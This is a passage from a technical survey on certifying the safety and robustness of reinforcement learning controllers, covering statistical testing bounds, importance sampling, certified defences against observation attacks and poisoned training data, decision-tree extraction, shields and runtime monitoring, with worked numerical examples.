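This distinction explains why conformal prediction can appear to improve on Clopper–Pearson. With 10,000 runs, conformal prediction can use the highest score as its bound, and the next run exceeds it with probability at most 1 in 10,001, or 0.01%. If all 10,000 runs are safe, this seems better than Clopper–Pearson's 0.03%. But an agent that fails in 0.02% of runs has a 13.5% chance of completing all 10,000 safely, and if it does, its next run still fails with probability 0.02%, not 0.01%. The Clopper–Pearson bound limits how often the tester can be misled in this way.

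Lindemann and colleagues describe a correction that gives conformal prediction a similar guarantee by raising the required level from 1 − δ to 1 − δ + √(ln(1/β)/(2K)). Coverage is then at least 1 − δ for all but a fraction β of possible data sets. With δ = β = 0.05 and 999 runs, the tester uses the 989th smallest score instead of the 950th. With 99 runs, the required level exceeds 100%, so the method gives no finite bound.

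Neither version guarantees the same coverage from every start. If the faulty halving agent starts from 0.1 in 90% of runs and from 1 in the rest, it fails in 1.1% of all runs but in 11% of the runs that start from 1. A guarantee for starts at 1 requires sampling those runs separately.

The method can also give warnings while an agent is running, as in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (2022), where STL stands for signal temporal logic. A predictor estimates the margin by which the current trajectory will satisfy its specification, and earlier runs show how much the predictor tends to overestimate that margin. If the predicted margin is 0.5 and the 95% bound on the overestimate is 0.3, the true margin is at least 0.2 with probability 95%.

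### Deployment conditions and late failures

All these results assume that the agent will meet the same distribution of conditions after testing as during it. A small change in that distribution can push the failure rate well above the bound. If 1% of the faulty halving agent's real runs start from 1 and the rest from 0.1, its failure rate is 0.11%, almost four times the bound from 10,000 failure-free runs at 0.1. Any mismatch between the simulator and the real system is a separate source of error.

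Robust conformal prediction widens the bound to allow for a limited difference between the two distributions. In an experiment in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025), only the robust version reached the target of 80% coverage after such a shift. But in a robot arm experiment in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023), two more conservative methods reached 80% without the correction because their bounds were already wider than necessary. The tester has to choose the limit on the shift in advance, and the guarantee does not apply if the real shift is larger.

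Runs can also be too short to reveal a failure. Suppose the halving agent has no faults, but the error in its observation of x grows by 0.01 at each step. The agent moves towards the wrong place, so its true position drifts away from the target at the same rate. Ten thousand runs of 150 steps would show no failure, yet every run fails soon after step 200. The length of a run should match the time the agent will operate between resets, and a bound for shorter runs should state their length.

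### Combining local proofs with operating conditions

Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics*, replace single runs with small proofs. They divide the possible starting states into sets, each large enough to cover the sensor error around a state. Reachability analysis then checks every trajectory from a set. They weight the results by the operational profile, the distribution of starting states expected in use, and calculate

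Σ G(Cᵢ)(1 − Pᵢ)

where G(Cᵢ) is the probability of starting in set Cᵢ and Pᵢ is the probability that the agent is safe from there. Dong and colleagues call the sum "reliability", but it is a probability of failure, so lower values are better.

Suppose 70% of starts fall in one set, 25% in a second and 5% in a third. If the analysis proves safety for the first two but not the third, the failure probability is at most 5%. This bound counts every start in the third set as a failure, although many may be safe. It holds only if the three sets cover all starts and the percentages are correct.

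The researchers applied the method to an underwater robot that steers itself into a docking cage. They collected data from a water tank and analyzed 500 starting states, because checking every possible starting state would have taken too much computation. The result is therefore a statistical estimate, and the formula gives no confidence bound for the states left out.

The estimated failure probability was higher than ordinary simulation gave. This could be because the proofs covered dangerous trajectories that the simulations missed, or because over-approximation produced false alarms. With the original version of the reachability tool POLAR, errors built up so quickly that almost every set appeared unsafe. A modified version gave tighter results and cut the average time from 128.5 seconds to 6.7.

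The method needs a complete model of the robot's motion and surroundings, so it cannot be used when the only option is to run the agent. Each local proof covers every starting state in a set, including rare ones that random sampling in simulation would probably miss.

### Estimating rare failures

Ordinary sampling is inefficient when failures are rare, because most runs don't fail. Estimating the faulty halving agent's failure probability with a typical error of 10% would take about 5.9 million runs starting from 0.1. Importance sampling simulates an altered system in which failures are more common, then corrects for the change by weighting each failing run by its probability in the original system divided by its probability in the altered one. The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of runs.

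Suppose we raise the fault probability from 0.1 to 0.9. Each fault then multiplies a run's weight by 0.1/0.9, or 1/9, and each normal step multiplies it by 0.9/0.1, or 9. A run that starts at state 0.1 and fails has five more faults than normal steps, so its weight is always (1/9)⁵. With faults this frequent, the state tends to grow and every run eventually fails. A single run therefore gives the exact failure probability, 1 in 59,049.

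This works perfectly only because we know how the agent fails. For more complicated systems, an algorithm has to learn which disturbances to make more likely, and the best choice usually depends on the current state. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) train such an algorithm in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*. On four systems that make sequences of decisions, their algorithm gave more accurate estimates than ordinary sampling and earlier forms of importance sampling.

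The altered simulation must be able to produce every kind of failure, an assumption that *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) states. Suppose the faulty halving agent also has a sensor defect that appears at the start of 1 run in 10,000 and always causes failure. The true failure probability is then about 0.0117%, seven times as high as before. If the altered simulation leaves out the defect, the estimate will stay too low no matter how many runs are added.

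Even if the defect still occurs at its original rate, 1,000 runs have a 90% chance of missing it. All the weights would then be identical, so the wrong estimate would look perfectly precise. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) proposes searching for failures in a transformed space, where separate kinds of failure are easier to sample, to make such omissions less likely.

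Importance sampling also requires the tester to know the original probabilities of the disturbances and to be able to change them, which is possible in many simulators but rarely with a real robot. The Clopper–Pearson bound doesn't apply, because the runs have different weights. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) proposes an estimator with a guarantee for a finite number of samples, which suits certification better than an estimate alone.

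### Falsification and testing

Testers who only want to find a failure don't need to track probabilities. Search-based testing scores each test by how close the agent came to failing and uses that score to choose further tests. Mazouni and colleagues describe two methods that use genetic algorithms, which keep the most promising tests, combine parts of them and make random changes. For the faulty halving agent, a search that can choose when faults occur would quickly find five faults in a row, which proves that the agent can fail from 0.1. But the share of tests that end in failure can't be used to estimate the 0.0017% probability, because the search favors failures.

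Metamorphic testing is useful when nobody knows the correct action. For the halving agent, reversing the sign of x should reverse the action. A policy that violates this rule has a defect, but one that satisfies it may still be dangerous. For example, the policy a = −2.5x satisfies the rule but overshoots by more at every step.

Coverage-guided testing looks for tests that exercise new parts of the network or reach new states. Coverage can show that a set of tests is too narrow, but high coverage is weak evidence of safety. For example, two runs of the faulty halving agent, from 1 and −1, are enough to activate both of its ReLU units, and there is a good chance that neither contains an early fault.

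None of these methods gives a guarantee when it finds no failures. They are most useful before a statistical test, for finding failures efficiently while the developer can still change the policy. The final test then needs new runs drawn from the operating conditions.

This area of research is still young. In *Testing reinforcement learning systems*, Sunba, Hassine and Ahmed (2026) reviewed 49 studies published between 2013 and May 2025, of which 57% appeared in 2023 and 2024. Most concern single agents, robustness and safety. The researchers identify eleven gaps, including a lack of validation in real applications, and criticize the reliance on simple tasks and underdeveloped test oracles, the rules that decide whether a test has failed. They also find that randomness makes fault detection inconsistent, since the same test may fail once and pass the next time. Testers who work in a simulator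 can avoid part of this problem by saving the random numbers from each failed run to reproduce it exactly.

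## Certifying behaviour when observations or training data are attacked

An attacker can choose the most harmful disturbance, which random test runs may never include. Certificates against attacks therefore have to cover every disturbance up to a stated size.

An agent that someone calls "certifiably robust" may come with any of three promises:

- **The action at one state does not change.** The attacker may alter that one observation by up to a stated size.
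- **The total reward stays above a bound.** The attacker may alter every observation in an episode, with a limit either on each change or on all the changes together.
- **The agent never reaches an unsafe state.** The attacker may again alter every observation, and the proof also needs a model of the environment.

Most of the methods below measure an attack's change to the inputs by its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the individual values. If the pixel values of an image run from 0 to 1, a change of length 2 could turn four values from 0 to 1 or shift 2,500 values by 0.04 each.

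### Choosing the action with the best guaranteed value

Many agents with a few possible actions use a Q-network to estimate each action's expected return, then take the action with the highest estimate. CARRL, the method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2019), instead takes the action whose value has the highest guaranteed lower bound. It assumes that the true state lies somewhere in a box around the observation and uses linear relaxation to calculate the lower bound for each action over that box.

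Suppose a robot's network assigns a value of 0.8 to driving straight and 0.6 to turning. Over the whole box of possible true states, the value of driving straight ranges from 0.2 to 0.9 and that of turning from 0.5 to 0.7. An ordinary agent drives straight, but CARRL turns because turning has the higher lower limit. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) also certifies how much value this choice can lose. The bound is the highest upper limit of any action minus the lower limit of the chosen one, here 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so turning is worth at most 0.4 less than the best action in any state in the box.

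This certificate provides none of the three guarantees. The agent may still act differently after an attack, and the values are the network's estimates, which Lütjens and colleagues assume to be optimal. In their simulation of a robot avoiding a pedestrian, wider boxes reduced collisions. But when the box extended more than about 0.1 m from the observation, the robot tended to run away from the pedestrian and never reach its goal. The researchers suspect that such boxes include states far from the training data, where the estimates are poor.

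CARRL's cart-pole result is also weaker evidence for the guarantee than it seems. Random errors of up to 0.25 in the observations cut the average balancing time from 199 steps to 141, and CARRL raised it back to 180 using a box that extends only 0.05 in each direction from the observed values. If the errors in the four readings are independent, the true state lies inside that box only 0.16% of the time, so the guarantee almost never applied.

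Normally distributed sensor errors have no maximum, so no finite box around the observation covers them all. Everett and colleagues suggest extending the box by two standard deviations for 95% confidence. The 95% holds for one reading, but with four independent readings the box contains the true state only about 83% of the time.

### Certifying that an action stays the same

Network bounds can also prove that a Q-network selects the same action for every observation in a region. An attack confined to that region then has no effect on the reward or the transition at that step, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) note in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. They also explain that this certificate does not carry over to continuous actions, such as a steering angle, because almost any change in the observation alters the action slightly.

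Randomized smoothing is an alternative that works for large networks and images. CROP, a framework by Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, applies it to Q-networks by averaging each action's value over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ:

Q̃(s, a) = E[Q(s + Δ, a)], with Δ drawn from N(0, σ²I)

The average changes gradually with s even if the network's own output jumps. CROP rescales the averaged values to run from 0 to 1. If q₁ is the highest and q₂ the second highest, the action stays the same for every change in the observation smaller than the certified radius

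r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The formula follows from the fact that a change of size d moves each Φ⁻¹(q) by at most d/σ. At worst, the best action's score falls by that amount while the runner-up's rises by the same amount, so the gap closes only when 2d/σ equals Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂).

With noise of 0.1 and values of 0.8 and 0.5, the radius is 0.05 × (0.842 − 0), or about 0.042. Doubling the noise would double the radius if the values stayed the same, but averaging over a wider area often brings them closer together. If doubling the noise changed the values to 0.65 and 0.5, the radius would fall to 0.039.

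CROP has to estimate the averages, so it runs the network on 10,000 noisy copies of the observation. It then uses Hoeffding's inequality to lower the best action's estimate and raise the runner-up's. At 95% confidence for each bound, the adjustment is 0.012, which reduces the radius in the example from 0.042 to 0.038. With only two actions, both bounds hold together with at least 90% confidence.

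The certificate applies only to the smoothed policy, since the original network may switch to another action after a much smaller change. Wu and colleagues report that averaging over 10,000 evaluations took between 2 and 9 seconds, which is far too long for most control tasks. An agent that averages over fewer copies decides faster, but it is more likely to choose a different action than the exact average would.

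### From actions to a bound on the reward

If the attack is smaller than the radius at every step, no action changes. In a deterministic environment, the agent then earns the same return as it would without the attack. To cover larger attacks, CROP also calculates a radius for each alternative action, using that action's value in place of q₂. It then follows every action that the attack could cause.

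Suppose an episode has two decisions, with radii of 0.05 and 0.02. An attack smaller than 0.02 changes neither action. Between 0.02 and 0.05, the attacker can change only the second action, so the search adds that branch. Above 0.05, the attacker can also change the first action, which leads to new states with their own radii. The certified bound is the lowest return on any branch. It holds even if the attacker reacts to the agent's actions, because the tree contains every sequence of actions the attacker could cause.

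The search needs a deterministic environment that can return to earlier states. It covers one starting state and a fixed number of steps. The tree can grow exponentially, and some searches took four to five days.

Every state in the tree has its own estimate, so the overall confidence is lower than the confidence at each state. Wu and colleagues give it as (1 − α)ᴺ, where α is the error allowed at each state and N is the number of states where an attack is possible. They expect N to be small because real attackers can usually alter only a few observations. But the attacker in their definition can alter every observation, and their Atari searches cover 200 steps. With α = 0.05, as in their experiments, and N = 200, the formula gives a confidence of about 0.0035%.

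Hoeffding's inequality is conservative, so the bounds are probably much more reliable than this, but the formula does not guarantee it. Reaching 95% confidence over 200 states requires an α of about 0.00026, which takes only 2.8 times as many noisy copies for the same precision.

Wu and colleagues tested agents trained with nine methods on the Atari games Pong and Freeway, cart-pole and a highway driving simulator. On Freeway, an agent trained with RadialRL, which minimizes a calculated worst-case loss, had a certified radius of 1.6 with noise of 1.0. Two versions of SA-MDP, the training method of Zhang and colleagues, reached radii above 2 with noise of 4.0, and the noise did not worsen their play when there was no attack. Conventionally trained agents played much worse as the noise increased, and their radii stayed small.

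The reward search certified that the RadialRL agent would score at least 2 points on Freeway against attacks of size 1.2 at every step. On Pong, which was much harder, almost every method worked best with noise of only 0.01 to 0.03, and the search gave non-zero bounds only for small attacks. On the cart-pole and highway tasks, the search covered only ten steps.

No attack in these tests reduced the reward below a certified bound, and over a wide range of attack sizes the bound equaled the reward under attack. Some agents that did equally well under attack had very different bounds, so testing against known attacks is a poor substitute for a certificate.

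### Attackers who adapt

The standard proof of randomized smoothing for classifiers compares two distributions of the noisy input, a Gaussian centered on the true input and the same Gaussian shifted by the attack. The same proof would also work for a whole episode if the attacker fixed every change in advance.

An attacker can choose each change to the observations after seeing what the agent has done so far. Suppose the attacker shifts the second observation up if the noise in the first was positive, and down if it was negative. The two noisy observations together then no longer follow a shifted Gaussian, because half of the distribution has moved one way and half the other, so the classifier proof does not apply. CROP includes a faster reward bound that treats the whole episode as one noisy input, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the bound does not hold against an attacker who adapts.

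*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) solves this problem. The agent adds fresh Gaussian noise to each observation and acts on the result, so it runs the network only once per decision. The attacker has a budget B for the whole episode, and the squared sizes of its changes to the observations may add up to at most B². A budget of 0.1 allows one change of size 0.1 or 100 changes of size 0.01.

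If the noisy agent achieves some result, such as winning a game, with probability at least p when nobody attacks, then under any such attack it achieves it with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

With noise of 0.1, an agent that wins 95% of the time is guaranteed to win at least 74% of the time against an attack budget of 0.1, and at least 36% of the time against a budget of 0.2.

To prove the bound, Kumar and colleagues first show that for any attacker who acts at random, some deterministic attacker does at least as much harm. They then show that, among all environments and policies with the same p, the worst case is one in which the attacker uses the whole budget to change a single number in the first observation. In that case the distribution is again a shifted Gaussian, so the classifier formula applies. Adapting may help an attacker in a particular game, but it cannot push the probability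 below the bound.

This theorem also shows that CROP's bound on a percentile of the return, such as the median, holds even against adaptive attackers. An attacker who makes H changes of size ε uses a budget of at most ε√H. With B = ε√H, the formula of Kumar and colleagues matches CROP's formula for the same noisy policy.

| | CROP's tree search | Policy smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the attacker | Size of each change | Budget for the whole episode |
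| Environment | Deterministic, able to return to earlier states | Any that one can run repeatedly |
| Actions | A few separate choices | Separate or continuous |
| Network runs per decision | 10,000 in the experiments | 1 |
| Certified quantity | Lowest return from one start | Average return or probability of success |

Kumar and colleagues estimated the bounds from 10,000 episodes at 95% confidence. They tested cart-pole, Freeway, a one-round version of Pong, and mountain car with continuous actions. On cart-pole and Pong, the smoothed agent's certified average score was higher than the score undefended agents achieved under attack.

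The guarantee weakens as episodes get longer. An attacker who can change each observation by 0.01 uses a budget of 0.1 over 100 steps but 1 over 10,000 steps. With a budget of 1 and noise of 0.1, the guaranteed success rate is practically zero for the earlier example, where the policy succeeded 95% of the time without an attack. Kumar and colleagues also found that their certificates did not scale to a full game of Pong.

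These methods protect a single agent from small changes to its observations. In games with several agents, an opponent can also do harm through its own actions. Everett and colleagues cite an opponent that learned to distract the other agent visually. The victim's sensors were accurate, so limiting sensor errors would not have helped. Kumar and colleagues suggest extending smoothing to several agents, but a 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues still lists multi-agent systems among the open challenges for verification.

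### Poisoned training data

An attacker may instead tamper with the data an agent learns from. This is a particular risk in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from recorded trajectories that others may have supplied. COPA, a 2022 framework, certifies agents against such attacks by training many policies on separate parts of the data and letting them vote.

Suppose a developer divides the trajectories into 50 groups, using a rule that looks only at the trajectory itself, and trains one policy on each group. In some state, 30 policies vote to brake, 12 to accelerate and 8 to steer. Each trajectory that an attacker adds or removes affects one group and so changes at most one vote. Eight changes can at worst make the vote 22 to 20, and the agent still brakes, but a ninth could produce a tie. Replacing a trajectory can affect two groups, because it removes one and adds another,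 so the certificate covers only four replacements.

COPA can also combine votes from several recent steps, and it searches possible trajectories for a lower bound on the reward, much as CROP does. Counting votes needs no random sampling, so the certificate has no confidence level. Training must be reproducible, because otherwise a policy could change even though its data did not. The certificate covers only the voting agent and does not protect against altered observations after training. Each of the 50 policies learns from about 2% of the data, which may make the agent worse at its task.

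### Why a stable action is not necessarily safe

For a single decision, robustness and safety can be the same property. If an obstacle is directly ahead and the agent normally turns, a proof that small sensor errors do not change its action also shows that they cannot make it drive forward. Marzari and colleagues point out that the same verifiers can therefore check both. Over a whole trajectory, an agent can have either property without the other.

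Suppose an attacker can shift the halving agent's observation by any error e between −1 and 1. Every non-zero error changes the action, so the agent has a certified radius of zero at every state. But its next state is 0.5x − 0.5e, which is between −1 and 1 whenever x and e are, so an agent that starts in this range stays safe forever. The attacker can still keep it from approaching 0. At x = 1, an error of −1 makes the observation 0, so the agent stays where it is. If the attacker repeats this error at every step and the reward is minus the agent's distance from 0, the undiscounted return falls without limit.

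A policy can also be robust to attacks on its observations and still be unsafe. For example, a policy that always chooses a = +1 ignores its observation, so no attack on the observation can change its action, but it reaches an unsafe state within three steps from any start between −1 and 1.

CROP's results on Pong show the same effect in a trained agent. The certified radius is small while the ball moves towards the opponent and grows as it approaches the agent's paddle, so the attacker can most easily change the action when the action matters least. The share of steps with a large radius is therefore a poor measure of how much harm an attack could do.

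A smoothed policy that is proven safe without an attack is also safe under attack if its certified radius exceeds the attack size at every state it can visit, not just at those in a few test runs. The attacker then cannot change the policy's actions, and so cannot affect the trajectory.

When these conditions fail, a verifier can include the sensor error in a closed-loop proof. At each step, it bounds the agent's actions over every observation the attacker could produce, then calculates the next states as usual. For the halving agent, if |x| is below 2 and the error is at most 2, |x| is also below 2 at the next step. The agent is therefore safe against errors twice as large as the example's, although its certified radius is zero.

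Policy smoothing adds Gaussian noise, which has no maximum, so a worst-case proof of this kind is impossible for the halving agent. The strongest available safety claim is a bound on the probability of failure, as with the faulty halving agent. With noise of 0.1, however, only a draw at least 30 standard deviations from zero could send the agent from 1 to an unsafe state in one step.

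## Replacing or restricting the policy so that it can be certified

Most of the methods described so far take the policy as given. If a proof fails, or the network is too large to analyze, developers can instead change the system until a proof succeeds. They can replace the network with a simpler policy, or keep the network and add a component that corrects its unsafe actions. The certificate then covers the changed system, not the original network.

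### Extracting a decision tree

A decision tree chooses an action by applying a series of tests to the state, such as whether x is above 0.5, until it reaches a leaf that contains the action. Each test usually involves a single variable, so the states that reach a given leaf form a box. A verifier can check these boxes one by one.

VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), trains such a tree to imitate a network:

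1. Run the network and record each state it visits, along with the action it chooses there.
2. Give each state a weight according to how much a wrong action could cost, and resample the data in proportion to the weights.
3. Fit a decision tree to the resampled data.
4. Run the tree, label each state it visits with the action the network would have chosen, add these states to the data and return to step 2.
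5. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that performs best.

Step 4 matters because the tree's mistakes can lead to states that the network never visits. The weight in step 2 is

w(s) = V(s) − min over a of Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the network's expected return from state s and Q(s, a) is the expected return if it first takes action a. Suppose that while the ball is far away in the video game Pong, the best action is worth 100 and the worst 98. The weight is then 2. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, the values might be 100 and 20, so VIPER samples that state 40 times as often.

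DAGGER, an earlier imitation method, treats all mistakes as equally bad. It needed a tree of 7,967 nodes for a perfect score in Atari Pong, while VIPER needed 769. Bastani and colleagues prove a bound on the reward lost through imitation, but the proof does not cover VIPER because it requires a convex training problem, and fitting a tree is not convex.

| Task | Tree | What the proof covers | Time |
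|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 nodes | How far each of five states can change before the action does | Under 3 s per state |
| Toy Pong, after a repair | 31 nodes before the repair | The agent never loses | Under 5 s |
| Cart-pole, moving right | 3 nodes | The pole stays up for ten steps | 1.5 s |
| Cart-pole, balancing in place | 3 nodes | Stability close to the target | 3.9 s |

For Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues had no model of the game's dynamics, so they could check only robustness. They calculated the distance from the current state to the box of each decision tree leaf that chooses a different action. The smallest distance is the exact certified radius. On a separately trained network, Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of five states and timed out after an hour on the fifth. The gap in speed between verifying the tree and verifying the network would probably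 be smaller today, because verifiers have improved a great deal since Reluplex.

Toy Pong replaces the opponent with a wall. The proof shows that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, so by induction the agent never misses it. The tree had played perfectly in simulation, but the first attempt at this proof failed because the solver produced a counterexample in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen and the paddle oscillates and misses it. Either adding one question at the top of the tree or lengthening the paddle fixed the problem.

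The original network did not fail on that counterexample, so imitation had introduced the fault. Bastani and colleagues point out that the network could still have other faults, which they had no way to check for. The proof for the repaired tree is therefore not evidence that the network is safe.

A tree can also lose good properties of the policy it imitates. Suppose a tree with three leaves imitates the halving agent: the action is −0.5 when x is above 0.5, +0.5 when x is below −0.5, and 0 otherwise. From any start between −1 and 1, the resulting agent moves to within 0.5 of the target and stays there, so it is easy to prove safe. But from 0.4 it never moves, whereas the halving agent converges to 0.

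Both cart-pole proofs are limited in scope. The first covers only ten steps of a 200-step task and uses a linear approximation of the motion. The second uses a more accurate polynomial approximation, but it covers only states in which all four variables are within 0.03 of the target. The tree in the second proof also imitates a conventional controller, not a neural network. The researchers first tried to prove stability for a tree extracted from a neural network, but neither the tree nor the network was stable, because the reward required only that the pole not fall.

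On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, a tree of 9,757 nodes earned 4,014 points, compared with 4,189 for the network. The researchers did not report a proof for the tree. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that VIPER works only with discrete actions, which is too strong, because this experiment used continuous ones. The same paper rightly notes that people can't follow the reasoning of a very deep tree, even though a computer can list its rules. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends the approach to several agents.

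Other methods extract programs instead of trees. PIRL searches a user-defined language for a short program that behaves like a trained network. Bastani and colleagues note that neural networks outperform PIRL's programs even on cart-pole. PROPEL repeatedly improves a policy that combines a program with a network, then fits a new program to the result, so it does not depend on imitating one fixed network.

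### Building a shield

A shield lets the network keep control except when its action could lead to a violation. The classic way to build one starts with a finite model of the environment and a specification in temporal logic. Suppose the agent in the running example has three actions, −0.4, 0 and +0.6. The specification requires that |x| never exceed 1, and that it not exceed 0.5 in three consecutive states.

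1. Translate the specification into an automaton, a simple machine that reads the trajectory one state at a time and remembers what the specification depends on. Here it counts consecutive states with |x| above 0.5.
2. Combine the automaton with the environment model, so that each combined state gives both x and the count.
3. Mark the combined states that violate the specification.
4. Mark any other state in which every action could lead to a marked state, and repeat until there are no more to mark.
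5. While the agent runs, block every action that could lead to a marked state.

At x = 0.8 with a count of 1, the agent may choose −0.4 or 0. With a count of 2, it may choose only −0.4, because the next state must be within 0.5 of the target. The actions the shield allows can therefore depend on the past as well as the current state.

Step 4 makes the shield block actions that lead to dead ends. At x = 1 with a count of 1, staying still breaks no rule immediately, but it raises the count to 2, and the best action then available reaches only 0.6, which is too far away. Step 4 marks the resulting state as a dead end, so the shield stops the agent from staying still in the earlier state. If the agent starts in an unmarked state, it always has at least one permitted action.

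Krasowski and colleagues describe a 2018 shield of this kind by Alshiekh and colleagues. The agent ranks several actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. If none is safe, it picks a safe action at random. This approach can enforce complicated rules, but it suits only small, finite environments. The time to build the shield grows exponentially with the number of states.

### Finding a safe set for continuous states

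For continuous states, developers usually calculate a safe set and allow only actions that keep the agent inside it. The set must exclude unsafe states and also be control invariant, which means that every state in it has at least one action that keeps the next state in the set, whatever disturbance occurs.

Suppose the environment pushes the agent away from the target, so the next state is 1.5x + a, and actions are limited to between −0.6 and 0.6. States with |x| of 2 or more are unsafe. A shield that checks only the next state would let the agent move to 1.3. From there, even the strongest correction at every step leads to 1.35, 1.43, 1.54, 1.71, 1.96 and finally 2.34. An agent in the set |x| ≤ 1 can always stay in it, since the strongest correction moves an agent at 1 to 0.9.

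Calculating an invariant set for a complicated system can be difficult. A predictive safety filter needs only a small one, and plans a route to it while the agent runs. The filter accepts an action if it can find further actions that lead safely to the set within a fixed number of steps. If it can't find a new plan at the next step, it continues with the previous plan.

### Masking, replacement and projection

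In the original environment, the next state is x + a. Suppose the safe set is |x| ≤ 1. At x = 0.8, the network proposes +0.6, which would move the agent to 1.4. The safe actions are between −1.8 and +0.2. The last column shows the effect on the next step, assuming actions are limited to between −0.6 and 0.6.

| Method | Action executed | Next state | Safe actions at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
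| Replacement by the halving agent's action | −0.4 | 0.4 | −0.6 to 0.6 |
| Projection to the closest safe action | +0.2 | 1.0 | −0.6 to 0 |
| Masking, with a choice of −0.4, 0 and +0.6 | −0.4 or 0 | 0.4 or 0.8 | −0.6 to 0.6, or −0.6 to 0.2 |

Projection changes the network's action least, but it takes the agent to the edge of the safe set and leaves it fewer options. In experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, a few unsafe proposals in a row could leave very few safe actions. Small rounding errors can also make an action on the edge unsafe. The researchers suggest projecting to a point slightly inside the set instead.

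Masking requires rescaling the probabilities of the remaining actions. If the network gives −0.4 a probability of 10%, 0 a probability of 30% and +0.6 a probability of 60%, blocking +0.6 raises the first two to 25% and 75%.

Masking is harder with continuous actions. Krasowski and colleagues propose shrinking the full range of actions to fit inside the safe range, but their formula requires both ranges to have the same center. At x = 0.8, the safe range of −0.6 to 0.2 therefore shrinks to −0.2 to 0.2, and a proposed action of −0.6 becomes −0.2. At x = 1, the only action left is 0, so an agent that reaches the edge can never leave it. The method is safe, but in this example it can keep the agent from doing its task.

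### What the benchmark found

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on an inverted pendulum and on a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane and has to hover in place. On each task, all three methods used the same safe set. They trained each of five learning algorithms ten times per configuration. No agent with a safety layer violated the specification during training, whereas the unprotected agents violated it on both tasks, even after their performance had leveled off.

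The methods differ more clearly on the quadrotor task. The table gives the average reward after training for three of the algorithms, where values closer to zero are better. The paper's reward formula produces only positive numbers, so the paper presumably shifted the scale. The percentages are the share of steps at which the safety layer changed the action. PPO and TD3 are standard learning algorithms.

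| Algorithm | No safety layer | Replacement by a random safe action | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.86 | −0.39 (23%) | −0.31 (47%) | −0.43 |
| PPO, discrete actions | −0.11 | −0.13 (2%) | −0.34 (46%) | −0.25 |
| TD3 | −0.90 | −0.19 (12%) | −0.25 (26%) | −0.16 |

Replacement did best on average across all five algorithms, but projection was better for continuous PPO and masking was better for TD3. The table gives no percentages for masking because the paper measures masking interventions differently, by comparing the size of the safe action set with its size at the target. As defined, that figure rises when the agent has more freedom, so it is hard to interpret as an intervention rate.

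A safety layer does not always reduce reward. The unprotected PPO agent with continuous actions and the unprotected TD3 agent had violation figures of 0.94 and 0.95, presumably shares of steps, and earned much less reward than the protected agents. With discrete actions, however, the unprotected PPO agent had no violations after training and earned slightly more reward than any protected agent in the table.

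How the agent learns from corrections also affects how often it needs them. With continuous PPO and random replacement, subtracting a penalty from the reward after each intervention cut interventions from 23% to 10% of steps and improved the reward from −0.39 to −0.28. When the agent instead learned as if it had chosen the safe action itself, interventions rose to 86% of steps, so the agent would be dangerous without its safety layer. PPO is designed to learn from actions chosen by its own policy, but the safety layer chose the corrected ones.

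No violations occurred, which confirms that the methods work when their assumptions hold. The experiment used linearized equations of motion for the quadrotor and drew disturbances from the bounded set that the safety check assumed, so it does not test what happens when the model is wrong.

### Using a verified program as the backup

The two approaches in this section can be combined. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) extracts a simple program from a trained network and proves an invariant for it. The network stays in control, and the program takes over only when the network's action would move the system outside the invariant.

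In the example above, the program could be a = −0.5x, with the invariant |x| ≤ 1. If the network outputs +0.6 at x = 0.8, that action would move the state outside this set, so the program's action of −0.4 replaces it. At x = 0.3, the same output leads to 0.9, so the system can use it, although the program's action would be −0.15. The combined system is safe because the program has a safe action at every state in the invariant.

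Since the program imitates the network, it should rarely need to intervene. But the invariant can be much smaller than the set of states from which safe control is possible, so the shield may block safe actions.

This method adds the program after training, so it does not prevent accidents during training. Revel, a 2020 method by Anderson and colleagues, protects the agent from the start. It trains the network with a verified backup policy in place and repeatedly fits a new backup to the improved network, proving each one safe before using it. These updates are useful because a fixed backup might keep blocking good actions that the network has since learned. Krasowski and colleagues report that Revel defines the safe states as an invariant set and checks actions against a worst-case linear model of the environment.

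### Monitoring the agent while it runs

At run time, a shield prevents bad actions, while a monitor only raises an alarm. Monitors are useful because every shield and certificate depends on a model that may be wrong or become outdated.

Some systems use one component to restrict the agent to approved actions and another to check whether each observed transition agrees with the model. Krasowski and colleagues describe work by Fulton and Platzer that does this. A 2019 version allows several candidate models and stays safe as long as at least one of them is correct at all times.

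In a deterministic system, a Lyapunov certificate is disproved if the function rises at even one step where it should fall. A supermartingale certificate only has to fall on average, so a single rise is weak evidence against it. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* solves this problem with a test based on betting against the certificate.

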